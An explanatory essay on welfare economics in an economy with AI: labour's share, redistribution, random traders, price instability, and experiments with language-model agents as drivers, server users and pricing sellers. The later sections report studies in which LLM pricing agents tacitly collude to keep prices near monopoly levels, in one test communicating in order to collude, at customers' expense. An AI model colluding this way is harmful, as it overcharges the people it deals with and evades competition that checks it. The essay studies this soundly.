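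Labour's share of income can shrink towards zero without wages falling. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 6 percent, total wages would stay the same. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), labour's share approaches zero while wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and average wages are higher than before. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo also thinks much human work may never be worth automating, because computing power has more important uses. By contrast, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which the workers whom AI can replace become worse off in absolute terms while the economy grows.

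The models therefore differ on whether people would become poorer, but none of the first theorem's conditions rules it out. A market could be efficient while many people had no income, if everything they needed belonged to somebody else.

Korinek and Stiglitz question whether such an outcome is efficient. If people could have bought insurance against AI before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have done so, and the winners would now be compensating the losers under contract. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about something before its invention, and partly because many of the people affected were not yet born. The first theorem assumes complete markets, which would include this insurance, so its absence violates that assumption. An economy can therefore be efficient when judged after people know their positions, yet inefficient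 when judged before they know them. On this argument, compensating displaced workers corrects a market failure.

### Redistributing ownership

The second theorem suggests redistributing ownership as a remedy and then letting the market work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* shows that taxes on the workers who gain could fund wage subsidies for those who lose, and leave everybody better off. The tax rate starts at zero and rises as the wages of replaceable workers fall. But the model avoids the usual problem with transfers, that taxes discourage work, by assuming that people work the same amount whatever they are paid. It also matters whether the transfers happen. Economists sometimes approve of a change because the winners could compensate the losers, but Waldmann objects that a merely potential improvement does nobody any good.

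Growiec and colleagues favour policies that draw on capital income. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on a share of that income. Another is a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and grows with capital income. A tax on the use of AI models would help at first, but its revenue would shrink relative to the economy as AI software became abundant and earned a smaller share of income.

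Universal basic capital comes close to what the second theorem recommends, but Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. The government would therefore have to keep part of the economy out of the market permanently. Owners might also move capital abroad, so both policies would work better with international cooperation.

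How much a tax on capital would cost the economy depends on what is scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the long-run gains from AI to go to the owners of resources that people and machines cannot produce more of, such as land. A government can tax these resources without reducing their supply. But if chips and robots are the bottleneck, as in the model of Growiec and colleagues, a heavy tax could discourage people from building them.

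### Rights and identities that do not behave like goods

Transfers of wealth can bring about a chosen allocation only if wealth can secure what matters in that allocation. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that wealth may stop doing this in an economy with superhuman AI, and lists seven conditions that the usual proof of the second theorem would then need. Of these, only convexity appears in the classical theorem.

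One condition concerns rights that no quantity of goods can replace. Suppose a good outcome for Ben includes control over his own medical treatment, and no amount of bread would make up for losing it. Prices and transfers are not enough to give him that control, so the government has to assign him the right and enforce it.

It must also be clear who counts. Classical theory starts from a fixed list of people, but AI systems may be able to copy, merge or split themselves. If a government gave an equal share of capital to every being whose welfare mattered, and an AI system that qualified made a thousand copies of itself, the government would need a rule about identity to decide whether it owed one share or 1,001 before it could calculate any transfers.

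Preferences also have to be stable. An AI system's choices might vary so much with context that no single ranking fits them, and somebody would have to decide which ranking counted as its welfare. A persuasive system might also change what Ben wants after he receives his transfer but before he trades, and he might then no longer choose the bundle the transfer was meant to let him buy. Perrier's remaining conditions cover AI systems that modify themselves and the ability of institutions to check that the intended outcome has occurred.

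Perrier proves only that the standard argument needs the conditions listed above, and leaves open whether another method could reach the same allocation. Perrier also takes no position on whether AI systems have welfare. The point about rights applies even without AI, since a transfer of wealth cannot give someone a vote. The problem of copies is newer, and it would directly affect a policy of equal ownership.

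### Whether satisfied preferences make people better off

So far, being better off has meant getting something one ranks higher. Waldmann argues that this confuses utility, a device for predicting choices, with welfare, an ethical concept. To him, saying that people maximize utility is like saying that nature abhors a vacuum. Someone who reliably picks a chocolate bar over a banana has revealed a ranking, even if the chocolate is ruining their health. Concluding that the chocolate makes them better off requires the further premise that people are better off with what they rank higher, which Waldmann traces to liberal philosophers such as John Stuart Mill. He mostly accepts this premise but denies that it is a scientific finding.

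Sen has raised two well-known objections to the premise. People sometimes act from commitment, for instance by keeping a promise that leaves them worse off, so their choices may not reveal what is good for them. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may also learn to want very little. They may be content with an allocation that leaves them hungry or uneducated, and a measure based on satisfied wants would miss this.

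The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks people's preferences can be good evidence of what makes them better off, but he denies that satisfying a preference is itself what makes them better off. Preferences are good evidence only when people choose for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge them well. Ben probably meets these conditions when he buys a loaf for lunch. He is less likely to meet them when he picks a pension, or when he takes a job because he has never expected anything better.

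## Whether traders ever reach the efficient equilibrium

The welfare theorems describe a market in equilibrium, and neither proves that a market will reach equilibrium. Real markets rarely have anyone like the imaginary auctioneer in Autor's notes, and people trade while prices are still wrong. Some economists have found that traders with almost no intelligence can come close to an efficient allocation. Others have found economies in which sensible price changes never lead to equilibrium.

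### Firms that survive by luck

The first theorem requires firms to maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms can't use profit maximization as a guide under uncertainty, because each plan has a range of possible outcomes, and a plan with a higher average profit may also carry a greater risk of ruin. He thought economists could still predict how an industry would behave, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their reasoning.

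In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded on that one set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course. Even long survival is weak evidence of foresight. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

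But selection achieves less than maximization would. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian pointed out that somebody wins a race even if none of the runners tries hard. If no bakery has tried a better oven, selection can't spread it.

### Random choice within a budget

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about consumers. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes his model, in which each consumer picks at random among the bundles that use up their budget. Peck (2006) works out what such consumers buy on average. Suppose many shoppers have $10 each, and each spends a random share of it on apples and the rest on loaves. On average they spend $5 on apples, which buys five apples at $1 each or two and a half at $2. Ana and Ben would buy the same quantities with $10 by maximizing. Demand falls when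 the price rises simply because people can afford fewer apples.

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014), who quotes the line, warns that a demand curve can slope down without the allocation being efficient. For example, if apples and loaves both cost $1 and utility is still apples times loaves, the random shoppers average a utility of about 16.7, while a shopper who bought five of each would get 25. Someone who bought nine apples and one loaf could trade with someone who bought the reverse, and both would gain.

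Israel Kirzner raised another objection in the same year. Becker's shoppers respond to prices but never change them. According to Econlib, Kirzner replied that a market can't reach equilibrium if everybody takes prices as given, so at least some traders must be acting purposefully.

### Markets of random traders

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerized trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote programs and asked him to enter one of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code that named random prices. A market of copies of this program did about as well as a market of students. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug.

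In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) reported results from a double auction, in which buyers can name bids and sellers asking prices at any time. When a bid and an asking price meet or cross, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price came first, and all other offers lapse. Each market had twelve traders, and the experimenters gave every buyer a private value and every seller a private cost for each unit. A buyer who values a unit at $100 and pays $80 gains $20. The market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible.

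Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand, and Ladley (2012) summarizes the results in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Business students reached an efficiency of about 99 percent. Programs that named random prices from 1 to 200 reached about 90 percent. Programs that also chose at random but could not name a price at which they would lose money reached about 99 percent, and their prices moved towards equilibrium during each trading period.

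Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, explain why the prices moved. In their example, the buyers' values run from 140 down to 50, the sellers' costs run from 30 up to 60, and the equilibrium price is between 55 and 60. The buyer with the highest value tends to bid high and the seller with the lowest cost tends to ask low, so these two are the most likely to trade first, at any price from 30 to 140. As such pairs leave, the range of possible prices narrows. If the trades happen in this order, the last pair must agree on a price between 55 and 65.

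The auction's rules also limit the damage from random bidding. Suppose one maker values a sack of cocoa at $100, a large crowd of others value it at $50, and each bids a random amount up to their own value. The crowd's best bid will be almost $50. The first maker beats it half the time, so the sack goes to a buyer who values it at $75 on average. If the crowd valued it at $10, the first maker would win nine times in ten, and the average would be $91. If the crowd valued it at $90, the first maker would usually lose, but each such mistake would lose only $10 of value, so the average would again be $91. The worst case is therefore 75 percent efficiency, which matches the figure Sunder gives for a market where the highest bid wins and bidders must honour their bids. The worst case rises to 81 percent if sellers also name prices and the market collects all offers before matching them. Handing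 out the sack by lottery could bring efficiency close to zero.

In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) found that random traders also reach efficient allocations in a two-good economy like Ana and Ben's.

### What random traders get wrong

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that whether prices moved towards equilibrium depended on the supply and demand curves that Gode and Sunder had chosen. When supply and demand are roughly mirror images, random prices above and below equilibrium cancel out. Otherwise the average price can be far from equilibrium, by an amount predictable from the probabilities.

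Suppose every buyer values a unit at $100, every seller can supply one for $50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is about $50. But sellers who choose prices at random ask for anything between $50 and $200, so the average price stays above $50. The allocation is still efficient, because it doesn't matter which seller makes the sale, but buyers pay more than the competitive price. The objection therefore weakens the claim about prices more than the claim about efficiency.

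Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a trading program that learns a little. It raises its target profit margin when others are trading at better prices than its own, and lowers it when it is missing out on trades. Markets of these programs behaved much more like markets of people. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, describes a 2001 experiment at IBM in which the programs outperformed the people they traded against, with an average efficiency of 1.03 against 0.88.

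Brewer and colleagues tested the explanation about narrowing prices. Whenever a trade used up a buyer's value or a seller's cost, the experimenters secretly passed it on to another participant, so the pool of possible trades never shrank. People's prices still converged to equilibrium, but the random programs' prices did not. People evidently contribute something the programs lack, although the experiment doesn't show what.

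*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 experiment and finds that the efficiency result depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. This fits Sunder's view that the rules are mostly responsible for the efficiency, but it also means that one can't assume the same efficiency under other rules.

### Prices that circle forever

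Most of these experiments had a single good that people bought with money. With three goods, even an auctioneer may fail to reach the equilibrium. Scarf (1960) gave the first examples in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*.

In a version of his simplest example, Ana owns ten apples, Ben owns ten loaves and Carol owns ten cheeses. Ana wants apples and loaves in equal numbers, and more of one is no use to her without more of the other. Ben wants loaves and cheeses in the same way, and Carol wants cheeses and apples. If every item costs $1, each person sells five items and buys five of the other good they want. This equilibrium is efficient, and no other relative prices would balance supply and demand.

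Suppose the auctioneer starts with apples at $2, and loaves and cheeses at $1. Ana's apples are worth $20, so she wants 6⅔ apples and 6⅔ loaves. Ben and Carol have $10 each. Ben wants five loaves and five cheeses, and Carol wants 3⅓ cheeses and 3⅓ apples. Together they want exactly ten apples, but 11⅔ loaves and only 8⅓ cheeses. The auctioneer therefore raises the price of loaves and lowers the price of cheeses. In time loaves become the most expensive good, then cheeses, then apples again.

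Scarf proved that the prices never stop changing. If each price changes at a rate equal to the demand for the good minus its supply, the sum of the squares of the three prices stays constant, and so does their product. At the start, the squares add up to 6 and the product is 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 are about $1.41 each, and their product is about 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, the prices never become equal.

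The preferences in this example are extreme, but Scarf found other examples with smoother preferences in which prices move away from the equilibrium. He thought instability was probably fairly common. Prices do converge if there are only two goods, as in Ana and Ben's economy, or if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases the demand for every other.

Prices can fail to settle even without an auctioneer. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), people traded in a double auction. Their average prices converged where Scarf's model predicted convergence, and circled in the predicted direction where it predicted circling. When there is an auctioneer, stability can depend on the rule for adjusting prices. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that an equilibrium can be unstable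 under one rule and stable under another.

Direct barter would not help Ana, Ben and Carol either. Ana wants Ben's loaves, but he has no use for apples, and the other two pairs have the same problem. They need a three-way exchange or something that works as money.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that assuming people are rational does not rule out such cases. Excess demand is the amount by which demand exceeds supply at given prices. In a market of ordinary maximizing consumers, it must change continuously with prices, stay the same if all prices double, and have a total value of zero across all goods. They proved that these are nearly the only restrictions. Any pattern that obeys them is the excess demand of some economy, as long as no price is close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods. Prices in that economy might cycle or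 move chaotically, and it might have many equilibria. But the proof allows any mixture of preferences and endowments, so it doesn't show how often real economies behave this way.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

A cleverer procedure than the auctioneer's might always find an equilibrium. Scarf later devised one that finds approximate equilibria, but it can take an extremely long time.

Computer scientists have since found a reason to think that no procedure is always fast. They compare the problem to following a path through a huge maze. The path has a beginning, so it must have an end, but there may be no way to find the end except to walk the whole path. In 2009 Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng studied markets where the value of an extra unit of a good falls in steps as a trader gets more of it. They proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium in these markets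 is as hard as any problem of this type, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Their proof did not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a conjecture about a different problem and was refuted by OpenAI's AI in October 2026.

If markets always reached equilibrium quickly, a computer could find the equilibrium quickly by simulating the traders. So if there is no fast way to compute equilibria, some markets must be slow to reach them, however intelligent the traders are. This applies to the worst case, and equilibria are much easier to compute when all goods are gross substitutes.

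### Fifty AI agents on two roads

Intelligent traders can also miss an equilibrium that is easy to find. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents chose between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road. If the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes, which is the lowest possible average, and nobody can gain by switching. This equilibrium is efficient, unlike the one in Pigou's toll-road example, so the drivers only have to reach it.

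The main experiment used 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off. After a random first day, each copy chose a road 59 times and could see its own routes and travel times from the previous five days. The experiment varied the daily message sent to all the copies.

| Daily message | Typical average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Both roads' travel times on the previous day | 71 minutes |
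| Which road was less crowded on the previous day | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96 percent stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. When 47 agents were on the crowded road, each took 95 minutes. Any one of them could have cut this to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did. All ten groups that received the warning settled into this pattern and were still in it after 100 rounds. Most of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

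If each driver had independently flipped a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes. Random choice does well because it spreads the drivers out, whereas copies of one model that read the same warning tend to draw the same conclusion. (Copies of one model can also threaten competition between sellers.) For the same reason, it helped to warn only some of the drivers. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes when all of them received the previous day's times, and 65 when five of them received the warning instead.

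Whether groups froze depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became more likely to avoid the emptier road after the warning, but their average times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes, and none of their groups froze. GPT-5.4 mini did not freeze when the researchers turned its reasoning on, though the warning still slowed it down. But more reasoning did not reliably prevent freezing. The newer GPT-6 Luna did not freeze without reasoning, yet at its default reasoning setting it froze in all ten runs, and the tip alone was enough to make it freeze.

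The researchers also tested 240 people in twelve groups of 20. Half of the groups saw the previous day's travel times, and half saw the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. The comparison with the agents is imperfect because the people earned a bonus for shorter trips, and every agent was instructed to consider how others might react.

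When people and agents shared the roads, people learned to take the one the agents avoided. In groups of five people and 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If agents like these drove on behalf of clients, the clients would bear the delay.

### An idle server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a related failure in newer models. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on one of two servers before a deadline. Server A broke down and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. After a reminder of the rules, no Claude Haiku 5.5 agent tried A. When the researchers showed the agents a record of one successful request to A, all of them chose A.

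In the main test, nine agents had one round left. A could complete six jobs and B could complete two, so eight of the nine agents could finish. When everyone chose A, only six finished and B went unused. An agent that switched to B would certainly have finished, compared with a six-in-nine chance at A. If each agent had independently picked A with a probability of about 74 percent, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

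None of the five models matched that figure after seeing the record of success. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and each completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to B and completed 4.9 jobs. Telling the Haiku agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing.

The researchers then gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. Sol and Gemini both completed an average of 7.25 jobs when every agent in a group had a different number, but only 5.1 and 5.5 respectively when the whole group had the same number. The overall share of requests that went to A was almost the same in both cases. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna nearly always did.

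Neither the roads nor the servers had a price. In an auction for places on the servers, heavy bidding for A would have made B cheaper by comparison, and some agents would probably have moved to B. Crowding onto A was also harmless when there was enough time or capacity. Luna and Haiku wasted nothing when there were six jobs left instead of nine, or when there was one more round to go.

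## Why many independent competitors are needed

The first theorem assumes that traders take prices as given, which Ana did not do when she sold only one of her ten apples to keep their price high. Market power is the ability to profit by moving the price. Each trader has less of it as the number of traders grows, provided they act separately.

### From two traders to two hundred

The economist Francis Edgeworth explained this in 1881 without assuming that anybody takes prices as given. He let people bargain however they liked and asked which agreements would last. An agreement fails if some group of traders could do better by trading only among themselves. Economists now call the set of allocations that pass this test the core.

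If Ana and Ben don't make a deal, each keeps what they already own, which is worth nothing to its owner. The core therefore contains every efficient division, from one that gives Ana nearly everything to one that gives Ben nearly everything, and which one they reach depends on who bargains better.

Now suppose there are two Anas and two Bens, and all four agree that each Ana will get four apples and four loaves, and each Ben six of each. The two Anas can break this agreement by making a better offer to one of the Bens and leaving the other out. These three own 20 apples and 10 loaves. If this Ben takes 8.6 apples and 4.3 loaves, and each Ana takes 5.7 apples and 2.85 loaves, his utility rises from 36 to about 37 and each Ana's from 16 to about 16.2.

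With two traders on each side, an agreement can last only if each Ana gets between 4.14 and 5.86 of each good. With ten on each side the range is 4.87 to 5.13, and with a hundred it is 4.99 to 5.01. As traders are added, the range narrows toward five of each, the competitive equilibrium.

Edgeworth conjectured that, in general, the core shrinks to the competitive equilibria as the number of traders grows. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved this in 1963 for economies that grow by adding more traders of the same types. In 1964 Robert Aumann proved that the core and the competitive equilibria coincide when there is a continuum of traders, each a negligible part of the whole.

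The argument works because each Ben will leave the others for a slightly better deal. If a hundred Bens bound themselves to bargain as a group, the Anas could not lure any of them away, and the Bens could hold out for nearly all the gains from trade.

### What a small number of sellers costs

Augustin Cournot's 1838 model shows how much harm it does to have only a few sellers. Suppose a good costs $20 a unit to produce, and customers buy *Q* units in total when the price is 100 − *Q* dollars. Each firm chooses how much to produce, treating the other firms' output as fixed. If the others produce *R* units, a firm that produces *q* makes a profit of (80 − *R* − *q*) × *q* dollars, which is largest when *q* is half of 80 − *R*. When *n* identical firms choose this way, each produces 80/(*n* + 1) units, and the price is (100 + 20*n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars.

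The surplus from a sale is what the unit is worth to the buyer minus what it costs to make. If the price were $20, customers would buy 80 units and the total surplus would be $3,200, the most this market can produce. At a higher price, some people who value the good at more than $20 go without it. With *n* competitors, the share of the possible surplus lost is 1/(*n* + 1)².

| Firms | Price | Surplus lost | Surplus to firms | Surplus to customers |
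|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | $46.67 | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | $36.00 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 9 | $28.00 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The waste shrinks much faster than the overcharge. Nine firms still charge 40 percent more than the good costs them, but only 1 percent of the surplus is lost. Efficiency concerns only that 1 percent, so anyone who cares about customers has reason to want more competitors than efficiency alone would require. (The calculation changes if production causes pollution, because a monopoly also makes less of that.)

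### Collusion without an agreement

Cournot's firms ignore how their rivals might react, but firms that compete every month have reason to consider it. Two firms could each make 20 units, half of what a monopolist would make, and earn $800 a month instead of the $711 they earn in Cournot's equilibrium. Either could cheat by making 30 units and earn $900 that month. But if the other then returned to Cournot's output for good, the firm that cheated would earn $89 less than $800 in every later month. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values a dollar next month at 53 cents or more today.

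This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. If nine firms shared the monopoly output, each could gain $316 by cheating for a month and would lose only $114 in each later month, so collusion would last only if they valued next month's dollar at 74 cents or more. Collusion is also harder to sustain when cheating is difficult to detect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula by which this minimum rises from 53 to 69 cents for two firms if a rival notices cheating only half the time.

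These are examples of the folk theorem in game theory, which states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. But competing every month is also an equilibrium. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem establishes which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one a given set of sellers will reach.

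### The first colluding algorithms

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported that simple learning programs could reach collusive prices. Two programs sold similar products and set prices repeatedly using Q-learning. In this method, a program keeps a table of the expected profit from each price in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude, they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it and then went back to the high price, according to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

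Economists disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. The pricing programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Some researchers also suspect that prices stay high only because the programs stop experimenting too soon. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites work in which forcing the programs to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level. But there is some evidence that the problem occurs in real markets. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

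### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but did not know how demand depended on price. It could leave itself notes for the next round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

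A unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price for two sellers was $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged $1.92. The competitive price is above cost because the products differ a little, so a seller who charges more doesn't lose every customer. The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version included an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, and the other included a sentence saying that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged about $1.69 with the sentence about undercutting and were higher with the instruction about profitability, which produced profits close to a monopolist's.

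The agents' notes help to explain this, since some warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs at an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Both replacements erased whatever else the agent had written, so that loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

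The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The average price was $1.79. Asking the model about its intentions is also little help. In 2024 ChatGPT assured a user that it would not help sellers collude. A shopkeeper could therefore use such an agent in good faith and still overcharge customers.

How high prices go depends on the model and its instructions. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra 2026), agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 charged more than the competitive price in 76 percent of runs under one set of instructions, but averaged less than the competitive price under the other. In each market Lee tested, four sellers all used the same inexpensive model. Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopolist could make, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent.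 GPT agents captured none of it, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers.

### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in a similar market. Their agents ran on an open DeepSeek model and were told to value future profits highly. The table gives the average price across ten runs for each number of sellers. With five sellers, prices never settled, so the table gives the lowest price in the last round instead.

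| Sellers | Price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The published figures in the third column compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee gives $1.33 for four sellers facing the same demand, and the same calculation gives $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. The last column uses these prices. By this measure, four sellers overcharge about as much as two, and only the group of five overcharges less, though still by more than the published 3 percent. The three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge, though they may have just settled on a round number.

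Differences between two sellers also lowered prices:

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| An agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
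| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

The folk theorem predicts the second and third rows. An agent that doesn't care about future profits has no reason to resist cheating, and one that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a price cut. Model size made almost no difference. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held a steady high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

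Lee found less benefit from diversity. Markets that mixed models from different companies did not, on the whole, collude less than markets with a single model. Adding Gemini agents, which opened at the highest prices, tended to make a market more collusive. Only markets with one agent from each of the four companies colluded significantly less than the average single-model market. The two experiments are compatible because Keppo and colleagues changed the sellers' goals, the information they could see and the kind of program they were, while Lee changed only the model. Buying software from different companies probably does little to prevent collusion if every seller gives it the same job.

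Researchers have also tried telling agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, close to cost. A warning helped less in Garra's experiment, where adding another seller that behaved randomly lowered prices more. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add a warning, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether it had.

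### The same model in two deployments

Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which competition should be strongest. The products are identical, customers buy only from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie share the sales. In theory, two sellers are enough to bring the price down almost to cost, because whoever charges more sells nothing. Most of the ordinary learning programs the researchers tested did end up pricing near cost, although some took millions of rounds.

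Pairs of agents running Gemini 3 Flash left customers with very different shares of the surplus depending on how the researchers deployed the agents. Customers kept 15 percent when each agent saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and set a price every round. They kept 95 percent when each agent saw a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices, which governed its pricing for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

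Further tests varied the deployment in a market with slightly different products. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the markup over the competitive price.

But hiding prices is not a dependable remedy. In one run, an agent that saw its rival's prices faced one that didn't. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, priced slightly below its rival most of the time and took 71 percent of the profits late in the run. Prices remained well above cost. Adding sellers did not reliably help either. In a run with four agents that set a price every round, by round 74 all four were charging the highest price customers would pay, and they continued to the end. This was a single run, so it shows only that this can happen.

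### Many agents and many independent agents

A market with a thousand AI agents may have far fewer than a thousand independent competitors. Agents can fail to be independent because they respond to one another, as colluding sellers do, or because they make the same mistakes, even if they ignore one another.

Hadfield and Koh consider the second problem for AI agents that shop on people's behalf. Nobody can specify their tastes completely, so the agents will sometimes buy the wrong things. These mistakes harm the people the agents shop for even if prices don't change. They can also distort prices, so that prices no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices won't be distorted this way if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero.

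Suppose 10,000 people each want five apples, and each person's agent typically orders about two too many or two too few. If the mistakes are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total order is typically off by about 200 apples in 50,000, or 0.4 percent. If the agents are copies that all order two too many, the total is off by 20,000 apples, or 40 percent. The extra orders raise the price, and growers plant more trees to supply apples that nobody wants.

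Even a weak correlation between shoppers' mistakes makes the total much less accurate. If the correlation between any two shoppers' mistakes is only 0.1, the total for these 10,000 shoppers is typically wrong by about 13 percent, the same as for ten shoppers with independent mistakes. Adding more shoppers barely helps, because the part of the mistake that they share never cancels.

We have good reasons to expect some correlation between agents' choices. In the two-road experiment, copies of one model that read the same warning crowded onto the same road. Hadfield and Koh add that agents may favour certain marketplaces or be manipulated. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents in ways that harmed customers.

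However, running the same model is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. Prices often stayed high in Lee's mixed markets, while identical Gemini agents competed hard in one of the two deployments. To judge whether sellers are independent, one has to know whether each would take a customer from the others if that were profitable.

### Whether AIs would check one another

Some people hope that if there are many powerful AI systems, they will restrain one another. Competition between sellers is a fairly simple case of mutual restraint. A seller that overcharges gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, so the rivals restrain it without meaning to protect anybody.

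Some research supports the hope. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between AI agents is fragile because it needs sellers with similar goals and information, and real firms differ in both. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shoppers to find and compare products with less effort than people can, which should make sellers compete harder. Controlling a few of the sellers may also be enough to keep prices competitive. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found that language models in a version of Cournot's market held back output, sometimes enough to raise prices to at least double the competitive level. When the largest few firms had to choose whatever output was most profitable given what the others had just done, prices returned to the competitive level. Firms following this rule never hold back output in the hope that others will do the same, so the other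 firms gain little by holding back.

But the agents in these experiments served their firms well at their customers' expense. An agent restrains another only when it gains by doing so, and when the two deal with each other repeatedly, it may gain more by leaving the other alone. Better agents could also have better ways to cooperate. The experiments mostly prevented the sellers from communicating, but Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate and did so to collude.

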